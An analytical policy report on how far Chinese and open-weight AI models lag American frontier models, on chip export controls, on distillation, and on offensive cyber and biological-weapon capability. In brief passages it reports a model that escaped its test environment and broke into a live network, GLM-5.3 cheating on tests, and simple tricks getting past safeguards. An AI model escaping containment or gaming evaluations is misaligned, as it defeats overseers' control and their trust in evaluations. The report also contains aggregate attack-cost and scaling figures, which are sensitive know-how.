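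| ECI, higher score required | Open-weight behind closed | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| ECI points | Open-weight behind closed | January to May 2026 | 8 points, or about 7 months |
| ECI | Chinese behind American | Average since 2023 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| Arena votes | Chinese behind American | March 2026 | 39 points (2.7 percent) |
| Arena votes | Open-weight behind closed | March 2026 | 49 points (3.4 percent) |
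| Bloomberg Intelligence | Chinese behind American | June 2026 | 6 percent |

### Widening or narrowing?

Since early 2025 the lag has moved up and down without a clear trend, shrinking when a Chinese developer releases a strong model and growing again when an American one does. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, gives approximate ECI values taken from Epoch's chart. Chinese models trailed American ones by about 26 points in September 2023 but by only 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. By November 2025 the gap had grown back to 9. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158, a difference of about four months at the recent pace.

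Other series give a similar picture, but each can be used to report that the gap is narrowing or widening. The gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence averaged 10 to 15 percent over the preceding year, then fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported a record low of around 3 percent. However, the lag between open-weight and closed models has lengthened slightly. Epoch's average lag was three months for 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, and the closed models' lead on Arena grew from 7 points in August 2024 to 49 in March 2026. Raschka's figure of 93 days for December 3 suggests that open models have not fallen further behind since then.

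In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the lag would grow and that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Ahmed attributes this to export controls, Chinese chips and software that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation. The forecast is modest, since nine months is well within the range that Epoch has recorded since 2023. A forum thread from earlier in the year, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, discussed a similar figure from a May 2026 evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

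The size of the gap probably depends more on the kind of task than on the month in which it is measured. Chinese models do best on public tests and in coding. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, which accounted for much of the improvement that Bloomberg Intelligence measured. In cybersecurity, too, a November 2026 House report argues that the usual assumption of a six-month lag no longer holds.

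Models from developers with fewer chips do worse on tests that their developers have not seen. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to score lower on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. A commenter in the forum thread explained CAISI's results for DeepSeek the same way, but also offered a less charitable explanation, that only the US government can run some of the tests on which American models win. Models trained by distillation have a related weakness. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's small "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

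All these comparisons also leave out models that American companies have built but not released. A developer has a hazardous capability as soon as it builds the model, so the capability stays with its first developer for longer than the published lag.

### The hardware gap is larger

Developers differ far more in their access to hardware than in their models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch estimates that the chips have the computing power of 81,000 H100s and draw 170 megawatts. The largest AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, draws about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

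Horinger has about a sixth of the leader's power but only about 7 percent of its computing capacity, because the leading American site gets more than twice as much computing from each watt as Huawei's does. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. On that trend, it would reach about 1.2 million by November 2026.

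Horinger has about as much computing capacity as the world's largest site had 27 months earlier, but the models are only a few months behind.

The difference is partly because developers do not need the largest site to train a good model. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Horinger could carry out that many in about five weeks at the utilisation assumed earlier for H100s. Huawei's chips may not reach that utilisation when tens of thousands work together, but even at half of it the run would take under three months. A bigger site helps more with running models for millions of users and trying out many ideas at once.

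Horinger is also only one site, and the gap between national totals is smaller. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an Epoch estimate that the United States has about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 percent, a nearly fivefold difference. Company budgets differ more. According to Epoch, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

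The gap is widest in new chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, which gives it roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power. By 2028 Nvidia should have 11 times as much memory and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its output would still be about 100 times Huawei's. China could narrow the gap by buying or smuggling more memory, but even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

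Chinese developers are nonetheless building large sites with domestic chips. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) has switched on part of a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and plans to train its GLM models there, Tom's Hardware reports. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, but has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026). Using Huawei's chips for customers' requests would still free DeepSeek's Nvidia chips for training.

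The earlier conversion of compute ratios into time fits the observed lag well. It implies that, with equally good methods, a rival with a fifth of the leader's compute would be about six months behind, and one with a tenth would be about eight months behind. But the fit could be a coincidence if Chinese developers have worse methods than American ones and copying roughly makes up the difference.

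### DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.1

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known case of a developer matching a richer rival. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s. Meta had used 30.84 million on H100s to train Llama 3.1-405B, released five months earlier, and V3 did better on most standard tests. The two chips have the same arithmetic speed, so the hours are roughly comparable, and DeepSeek used about an eleventh as many. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives the $5.6 million training cost mentioned earlier.

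Nearly all of that difference comes from one design choice. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama used all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, while V3, a mixture-of-experts model, used only 37 billion, which is also an elevenfold difference. Researchers had published mixture-of-experts designs years before the chip controls began, and Meta chose the simpler design because it is easier to train. The case mostly shows how wasteful Llama was, which is why a critic wanted to drop it from the catch-up estimates.

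GPT-4 is a fairer benchmark. In Epoch's data, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and 21 months later V3 took 3.3 × 10^24, about a sixth as many, which is a fall of almost threefold a year. V3 also scored about 7 points higher on the ECI, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen faster. This decline is well within the normal range of progress and required no special Chinese breakthrough.

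The 2.79 million GPU-hours leave out DeepSeek's failed runs and experiments. Epoch finds that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. A laboratory with only enough compute for the final run would not have found the training recipe.

The pattern holds for more recent models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and scored 148 on the ECI. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 with perhaps 6.6 × 10^25, though Epoch labels that estimate speculative. On these estimates, Moonshot came close to GPT-5 within six months, with less than a tenth of the compute.

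### Why the lag does not isolate the effect of chip controls

Attributing the lag to chip controls requires knowing how far behind the same developers would be without them. Some factors make the observed lag shorter than it would be if the controls were well enforced, and others would keep Chinese developers behind even without the controls.

Chinese developers have trained many of their models on American chips, such as DeepSeek's H800s and stockpiled A100s. Smuggling has added many more. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips in China account for 1.5 gigawatts, almost nine times Horinger's power. Those chips also do more computing per watt. Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips abroad until November 2026. Models released in 2026 therefore show what developers can do under leaky controls rather than with Huawei's chips alone.

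Developers also learn from one another's publications, as in the V3 case, but American companies benefit too. Chinese laboratories now publish more of what they know than American ones, so this exchange may slightly favour the Americans.

Distillation helps the follower much more than the leader. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' outputs. They also say American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models.

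According to SCSP's report, Anthropic's accusations cover the collection of at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes 28.8 million of these exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, who used almost 25,000 accounts over six weeks in spring 2026. Each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might send, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to spot. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

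These figures come from Anthropic, and they show that copying happened on a large scale but not how much it improved anyone's models. SCSP favours stronger protection against distillation, but accepts that Chinese companies have made real engineering gains and that benchmark scores cannot separate these from the effects of copying. Zhipu does not fit easily with the committees' finding. It is not among the four companies in Anthropic's count (Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek), yet its models were among the strongest Chinese releases of 2026. It is also on the US Entity List, which bars American firms from selling to it without a licence, and seems to have trained recent models on Huawei chips. Zhipu may have distilled from other companies' models, or from Anthropic's without being noticed. Still, the committees' "much" is a judgement about proportions, and nobody has published the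 data that would support a percentage.

Other factors would hold Chinese developers back even if they had unlimited chips. They have less money than the American leaders. Epoch finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Many of the best Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

A lag behind the American leaders does not by itself prove that chip controls caused it, because a company that faces no controls can lag as far behind. The French company Mistral can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, but its best model scored 1,416 in Stanford's Arena data for March 2026, below the best models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek (1,424) and Alibaba (1,449).

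### What supporters and critics infer

Supporters of the controls attribute the short lag to workarounds. Anthropic argues that smuggling, other evasion and distillation have let China stay close behind, and that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping them. It called for tighter controls again in July 2026 (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic competes with the developers it wants to restrict, but its argument could still be right. Even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

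Anthropic's range looks optimistic for chip controls alone. By the conversion above, the twelvefold compute gap that Rhodium Group expects from strict enforcement in 2027 amounts to a lead of about nine months. A 12-month lead would require a gap of about 26-fold, and a 24-month lead about 700-fold. These numbers are very rough because the conversion is based on a few Llama models, but they suggest that most of a two-year lead would have to come from better American methods that Chinese developers could not copy.

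Critics say that a lag of a few months after four years of controls means the policy has failed, or has backfired by forcing Chinese companies to become efficient and to buy domestic chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that it has backfired. Zhipu's gigawatt site and the low training budgets of Chinese models are consistent with his argument, but the controls may not have caused either. Epoch doubts that poorer laboratories invent better methods faster, which weakens the claim about efficiency, and China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that the advances have left American policy at a crossroads, and both supporters and critics of the controls can cite them as evidence.

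The lag alone cannot settle this disagreement, because each side can explain a result that seems to count against it. Supporters of the controls can blame a shrinking lag on poor enforcement, and critics can attribute a growing lag to American companies spending more.

A better comparison would vary one cause at a time. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) propose separating China's homegrown capabilities, which come from its own chips, researchers and data, from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. Chinese progress would slow too if it is mostly derived, but if it is mostly homegrown, Chinese developers would keep going and overtake the American companies.

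Short of an actual slowdown, models that American companies withhold from the public provide a partial test of how much distillation helps Chinese developers keep up. Developers cannot distil a model they cannot query, so if Chinese developers take much longer to match withheld models than released ones, distillation explains a large part of their usual speed. The first evidence suggests that it does not. The House committees cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's September 2026 model was comparable to Mythos Preview at building cyber exploits. Anthropic had declined to release Mythos Preview generally five months earlier. However, one case in one field proves little, and Zhipu could have learned from weaker models that were public.

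The November 2026 remote-access rule offers a way to test whether a shortage of chips causes the lag. Supporters of chip controls should expect the lag on private tests to grow over the next year or two, most at companies that relied on rented Nvidia chips and least at those that already train on Huawei's. Critics should expect little difference between the two groups. The effect will take time to appear because models trained before the rule will keep coming out well into 2027. The crackdown on distillation comes at about the same time, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate, so analysts would also need to compare companies that distilled heavily with companies that didn't. Mistral or another small developer with unrestricted access to chips could be a control group. If it falls behind the American leaders as fast as the Chinese companies do, a shortage of chips is probably not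 the main reason the Chinese companies are falling behind.

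## Can offensive cyber capability be kept out of reach?

The lag of four to nine months on general tests is an average, and a particular dangerous skill may spread faster or slower. Cyberattack skills are a good test case because testers can see whether a break-in worked. Researchers test whether a model can find vulnerabilities (flaws in software), write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and work through a network until it has full control. They usually test single skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. They test whole intrusions on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of vulnerable machines.

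### What Claude Mythos showed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software first.

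The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over The Last Ones, a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given a way in.

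Some security experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating what Mythos could do. Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt, according to the forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. The main dispute was whether older models could already do most of what Mythos did, in which case withholding Mythos protected nobody.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found a clear jump in one skill and an uncertain one in another. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a cyber version of its capabilities index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, was about three months ahead. Some sceptics saw little difference between the two models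 because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos, which was no better than GPT-5.5, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so defenders were also searching much harder than before. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already scanned it with several AI tools, and Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A start-up called AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already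 very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos's main improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

Closed models have since far surpassed Mythos Preview. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route to a takeover. With their cyber safeguards switched off, OpenAI's two Astra models took over the range in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

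### How far behind the open-weight models are

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, was AISI's first public measurement of the gap. Researchers gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a technically minded beginner to work for someone with more than ten years' experience. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

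The lag is longer on the simulated network, but AISI trusts that result less because it has only a few ranges. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, perhaps because it lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. CAISI similarly judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

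AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A test came within weeks, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 led all open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index. Stewart reports that it scored 160, above GPT-5.4 from March (157) but below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165) from April. By October, the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

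Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is closer to AISI's estimate of four to seven months than it appears, because the two use different end dates. AISI measures from one model's release to the other's, while Epoch counted back from October, two months after Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 trailed GPT-5.4 by about five months.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
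|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Frontier models of the time | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
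| Lee and Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months, as of October |

Anthropic's researchers put GLM-5.3 closer to Mythos than Epoch's score does. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the security company Irregular also saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). The cheating may have inflated some of the model's scores, though it would probably not deter a criminal from using the model.

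GLM-5.3 weakens the case that chip controls can deny offensive cyber capability. Zhipu, which seems to train on Huawei chips, built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credits every improvement to post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A rule aimed at very large pretraining runs would therefore not have covered the work done between the two releases. But post-training can also use a great deal of compute, so a severe chip shortage might still have delayed the model.

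A lag of a few months also means a substantial gap in ability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks between a third and a little over half as long as those the leading model can. But if the lag stays the same, an open-weight model able to take over a network like Zero Energy could arrive in the first half of 2027.

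### The Cyber Weapon Index

All these lags compare models, but an attacker uses a model together with other software. In September 2026, the American defence contractor Booz Allen examined the difference in *The Offensive Frontier*. Testers had 18 American and Chinese models attack a corporate network and checked from the network's own logs how far each one got. They also tested whether a model could find flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source code. The firm's Cyber Weapon Index is the average of a model's scores on the two tests, each out of 100.

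Claude Mythos scored highest, with 80, followed by Grok-4.5 with 49. The best Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, scored 38 and 37. All but one of the models broke into the network, but only Mythos reliably took over all of it. The hardest test involved a real, previously unknown flaw in a large software library, and only Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. Finding flaws in compiled code appears to be rarer than finding them in readable source code, which most of Epoch's examples involved. That may explain why the result seems to conflict with Epoch's view that many models are good at finding flaws.

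Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness, which is software that connects a model to tools and memory and helps it recover from mistakes. Sonnet had ranked 15th on its own, with a score of 13. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that it matched the leader with the harness. Export rules on chips don't cover such software, and a developer can copy it for free. Booz Allen did not test open-weight or Chinese models with an optimised harness, but if they gain as much as Sonnet did, their real lag in attack ability is shorter than the lag between the models alone.

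Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells AI-based cyber defences. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* mentions a new product alongside the findings, and repeats the firm's claim that its countermeasures cut autonomous attackers' success by more than 95 percent in testing. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, the security practitioner Sanabria (2026) likes the simplicity of the tests but notes that Booz Allen left out what each attack cost. Sanabria also suspects that nobody was actively trying to stop the attacks, although Booz Allen calls the network defended.

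Booz Allen also predicted in September that most models would be able to carry out a full intrusion within six months. By October 28, three of the 30 models then in the index could do so, according to Booz Allen (2026). The forecast runs until March, but it looks too fast for the field as a whole. The leading Chinese models have improved quickly, though. GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers, entered the index in seventh place. It raised the best Chinese score for carrying out an intrusion from 47 to 70, compared with a best American score of 86.

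### What chips still limit

Once the weights are public, a shortage of chips limits only how many attacks someone can carry out. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* explains that volume matters because most organisations relied for years on what it calls attacker scarcity. Sophisticated attacks needed a lot of time from rare experts, so attackers could pursue only a few targets. An AI agent replaces much of that time with computing, which an attacker can buy.

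By AISI's figures, one attempt at The Last Ones with a budget of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $10,000, an attacker could make about 118 attempts with Opus, 217 with GLM-5.2 or 8,400 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro gets less far into a network, so its low price helps an attacker most against targets that are easy to break into.

The number of chips an actor owns limits how many attempts it can make each day. The eight-chip server in the earlier example could make about 23 attempts of this length a day. A data centre just below the licensing threshold in the November 2026 remote-access rule has the computing power of about 760 H100s, enough for roughly 2,200 attempts a day. An intelligence service that wanted to make 100,000 attempts a day would need around 35,000 H100s, so a chip control could hinder a campaign of that size.

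More computing also lets an agent work on one target for longer. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of a study by Lyptus Research, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, the task length rose to 10.5 hours. AISI likewise found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, the most it allowed. An actor short of chips has to choose between many brief attacks and a few persistent ones. But GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 suggests that extra computing doesn't always make up for a weaker model.

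Some attacks need very little computing per victim. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that had become public before users received the update. The model produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, as Stewart notes, and the same exploit can work against everyone who has not yet updated. Because an attacker has to develop such an exploit only once, limiting the number of agents they can run does little against it.

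### Attacks in 2026

The first large AI-run espionage campaign on record used a closed model, Claude. Anthropic disclosed in late 2025 that attackers had used it to automate 80 to 90 percent of the operation. Keeping the weights private let Anthropic detect the campaign but did not prevent it. Booz Allen describes two more cases from 2026. In July, an AI model found new vulnerabilities on its own, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. By mid-August, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country.

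In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, describes a rise in reported attacks in the autumn. People called the accompanying rush of critical vulnerability disclosures "Black October". At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars, though Lambert gives this little weight because the crypto industry has a long history of hacks.

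None of this shows which models the attackers used. GLM-5.3 had become available shortly before, but stronger closed models came out in the same months. If open-weight models mainly increase the number of attacks, a chip shortage should in principle limit them, because each attack requires computing power. But an attempt costs $46 or less, so ordinary criminals can afford a great many.

Most criminals may not need the most advanced models. In September Sanabria saw evidence that attackers used AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of some attacks, but little evidence that they commonly used it to create zero-day exploits. They can still get into plenty of networks through flaws that are years old, so they have no reason to do the extra work of creating new exploits. A cheap model that can handle routine steps may therefore matter more to most criminals than the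 most advanced capability, and open-weight models have been able to handle those steps for some time.

### Can defenders use a few months?

A short delay can help more in computer security than in other fields, because defenders can use the stronger model first. Once they fix a flaw and users install the update, no later model can exploit it. Fasano and colleagues credit Glasswing's partners with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models reached the public about five months later.

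That figure counts flaws found, not flaws repaired, so it doesn't show how much safer the software was when GLM-5.3 arrived.

The repair work has also kept growing. The number of serious vulnerabilities was already far above its 2025 level in May, and in late October Lambert described the rise as exponential and expected it to take a long time to level off. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were strained, and took this as a sign that the system is working. But a strained system may still leave many flaws unfixed for longer than a lag of four to seven months.

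The Firefox test also shows that publishing a fix can briefly raise the risk of attack. The fix reveals where the flaw was, and a model can now turn that information into an exploit before users receive the update. Defenders can shorten this period by shipping updates sooner, which requires no control over chips or models. In its June review, Epoch expected that once abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, attacks would increase unless organisations patched much faster.

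Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month by then, and he saw little sign of the disaster others had predicted. After Black October, he largely stands by the argument but admits he is nervous about it. He now doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He still distinguishes between technology companies working harder to secure their products and public infrastructure failing, and so far he has seen only the former.

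Lambert's claim was about April, before defenders had their head start. Later events cannot show how a leak would have gone then, because Glasswing's partners had been finding flaws in the meantime. The evidence from autumn fits his view that wide access brings turbulence rather than collapse, but it fits the view that the delay helped equally well.

He also argues that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders. An organisation can run one on its own machines without sending sensitive code or logs to another company, as AISI points out, and the supplier can't withdraw it during an emergency. Closed models are less dependable because their safeguards often can't tell a defender from an attacker. When Booz Allen updated its index in October, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused its attack tests because the firm lacked specially authorised accounts. GLM-5.2, by contrast, refused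 none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, so both defenders and attackers can rely on it to comply.

Open models most help defenders who have staff to act on what the models find. A large software company can search its code, test a fix and ship it within days. A hospital or small firm usually has to wait for its suppliers and then install the update, while an attacker with the same model can start at once.

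## Can help with biological weapons be kept out of reach?

Making a biological weapon takes physical work in a laboratory, and AI can help with only part of it. General language models such as ChatGPT and Claude can advise someone planning an experiment or working out why one failed. Specialised biological models, trained on protein and genome data, can predict how molecules behave or design new ones. Chip controls do little to restrict either kind, because language models with expert-level knowledge of virology are already public and many specialised models need so little compute that a university group can train them.

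### Expert-level scores in open models

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, uses the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses. Many of its questions require working out why an experiment went wrong, a skill virologists usually learn from experience rather than from textbooks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on the test.

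In 2025 several developers added safeguards even though they had no proof that their models were dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as "High capability", and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning under that company's rules. Such safeguards work reliably only while the developer keeps the model's weights private.

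OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that they scored above the average human baseline of 40 percent on virology troubleshooting, but below o3, another OpenAI model. The gpt-oss models and o3 all did worse than experts on questions about faulty laboratory protocols.

Open models were well past that point by November 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the American developer's first open-weight model, Beam, with twelve others on four SecureBio tests. On three of the tests, a model must pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and a partly right answer earns nothing. Experts score low under this rule, even on questions in their own fields.

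| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced biology, written answers | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| VCT, text-only questions | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on the test about human pathogens, and the lowest score was 48.3 percent. One of the models, gpt-oss-120b, had been public for 15 months.

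On these tests, access to better chips made little difference. Reflection AI ran Beam's reinforcement learning on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips, which China cannot legally buy. Zhipu seems to train on Huawei chips, yet its GLM-5.2 did better than Beam on the VCT and almost equalled it on the pathogen test.

Running an AI model as an adviser also takes very little hardware. Novices in a 2025 laboratory trial, described below, sent the models about 23 prompts a day. If each answer took 5,000 tokens, the models would produce 115,000 tokens a day. A single H100 running the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier example could produce that many in under 20 minutes.

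Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it adds nothing material to what comparable open-weight models already make possible. This is a reasonable standard for a single developer, since the other twelve models would still be available if Beam had been withheld. But if every developer applies it, the capability available to the public can keep rising through a series of releases that each add little.

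### Why a high score is not the same as uplift

A benchmark tests whether a model can answer a question that an expert has already worded clearly, but uplift depends on what a particular person manages to do with the model. A novice may not know what to ask, may fail to spot a wrong answer, or may lack the manual skill to follow a right one. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of how far current evaluations are from estimating real-world risk. To measure uplift directly, researchers have to compare people who use AI with people who don't.

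Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices computer-based problems from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants who could use several leading models of mid-2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95 percent interval: 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also answered four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

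Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) likewise found that every AI agent they tested beat the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks.

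Laboratory work has given a very different result so far. By early 2025, models had begun to beat experts on biology tests, but it was unclear whether a novice could use one to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do (METR, 2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. In summer 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked without human guidance on tasks that model virus production, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

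Four people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), and so did five people without it (6.6 percent).

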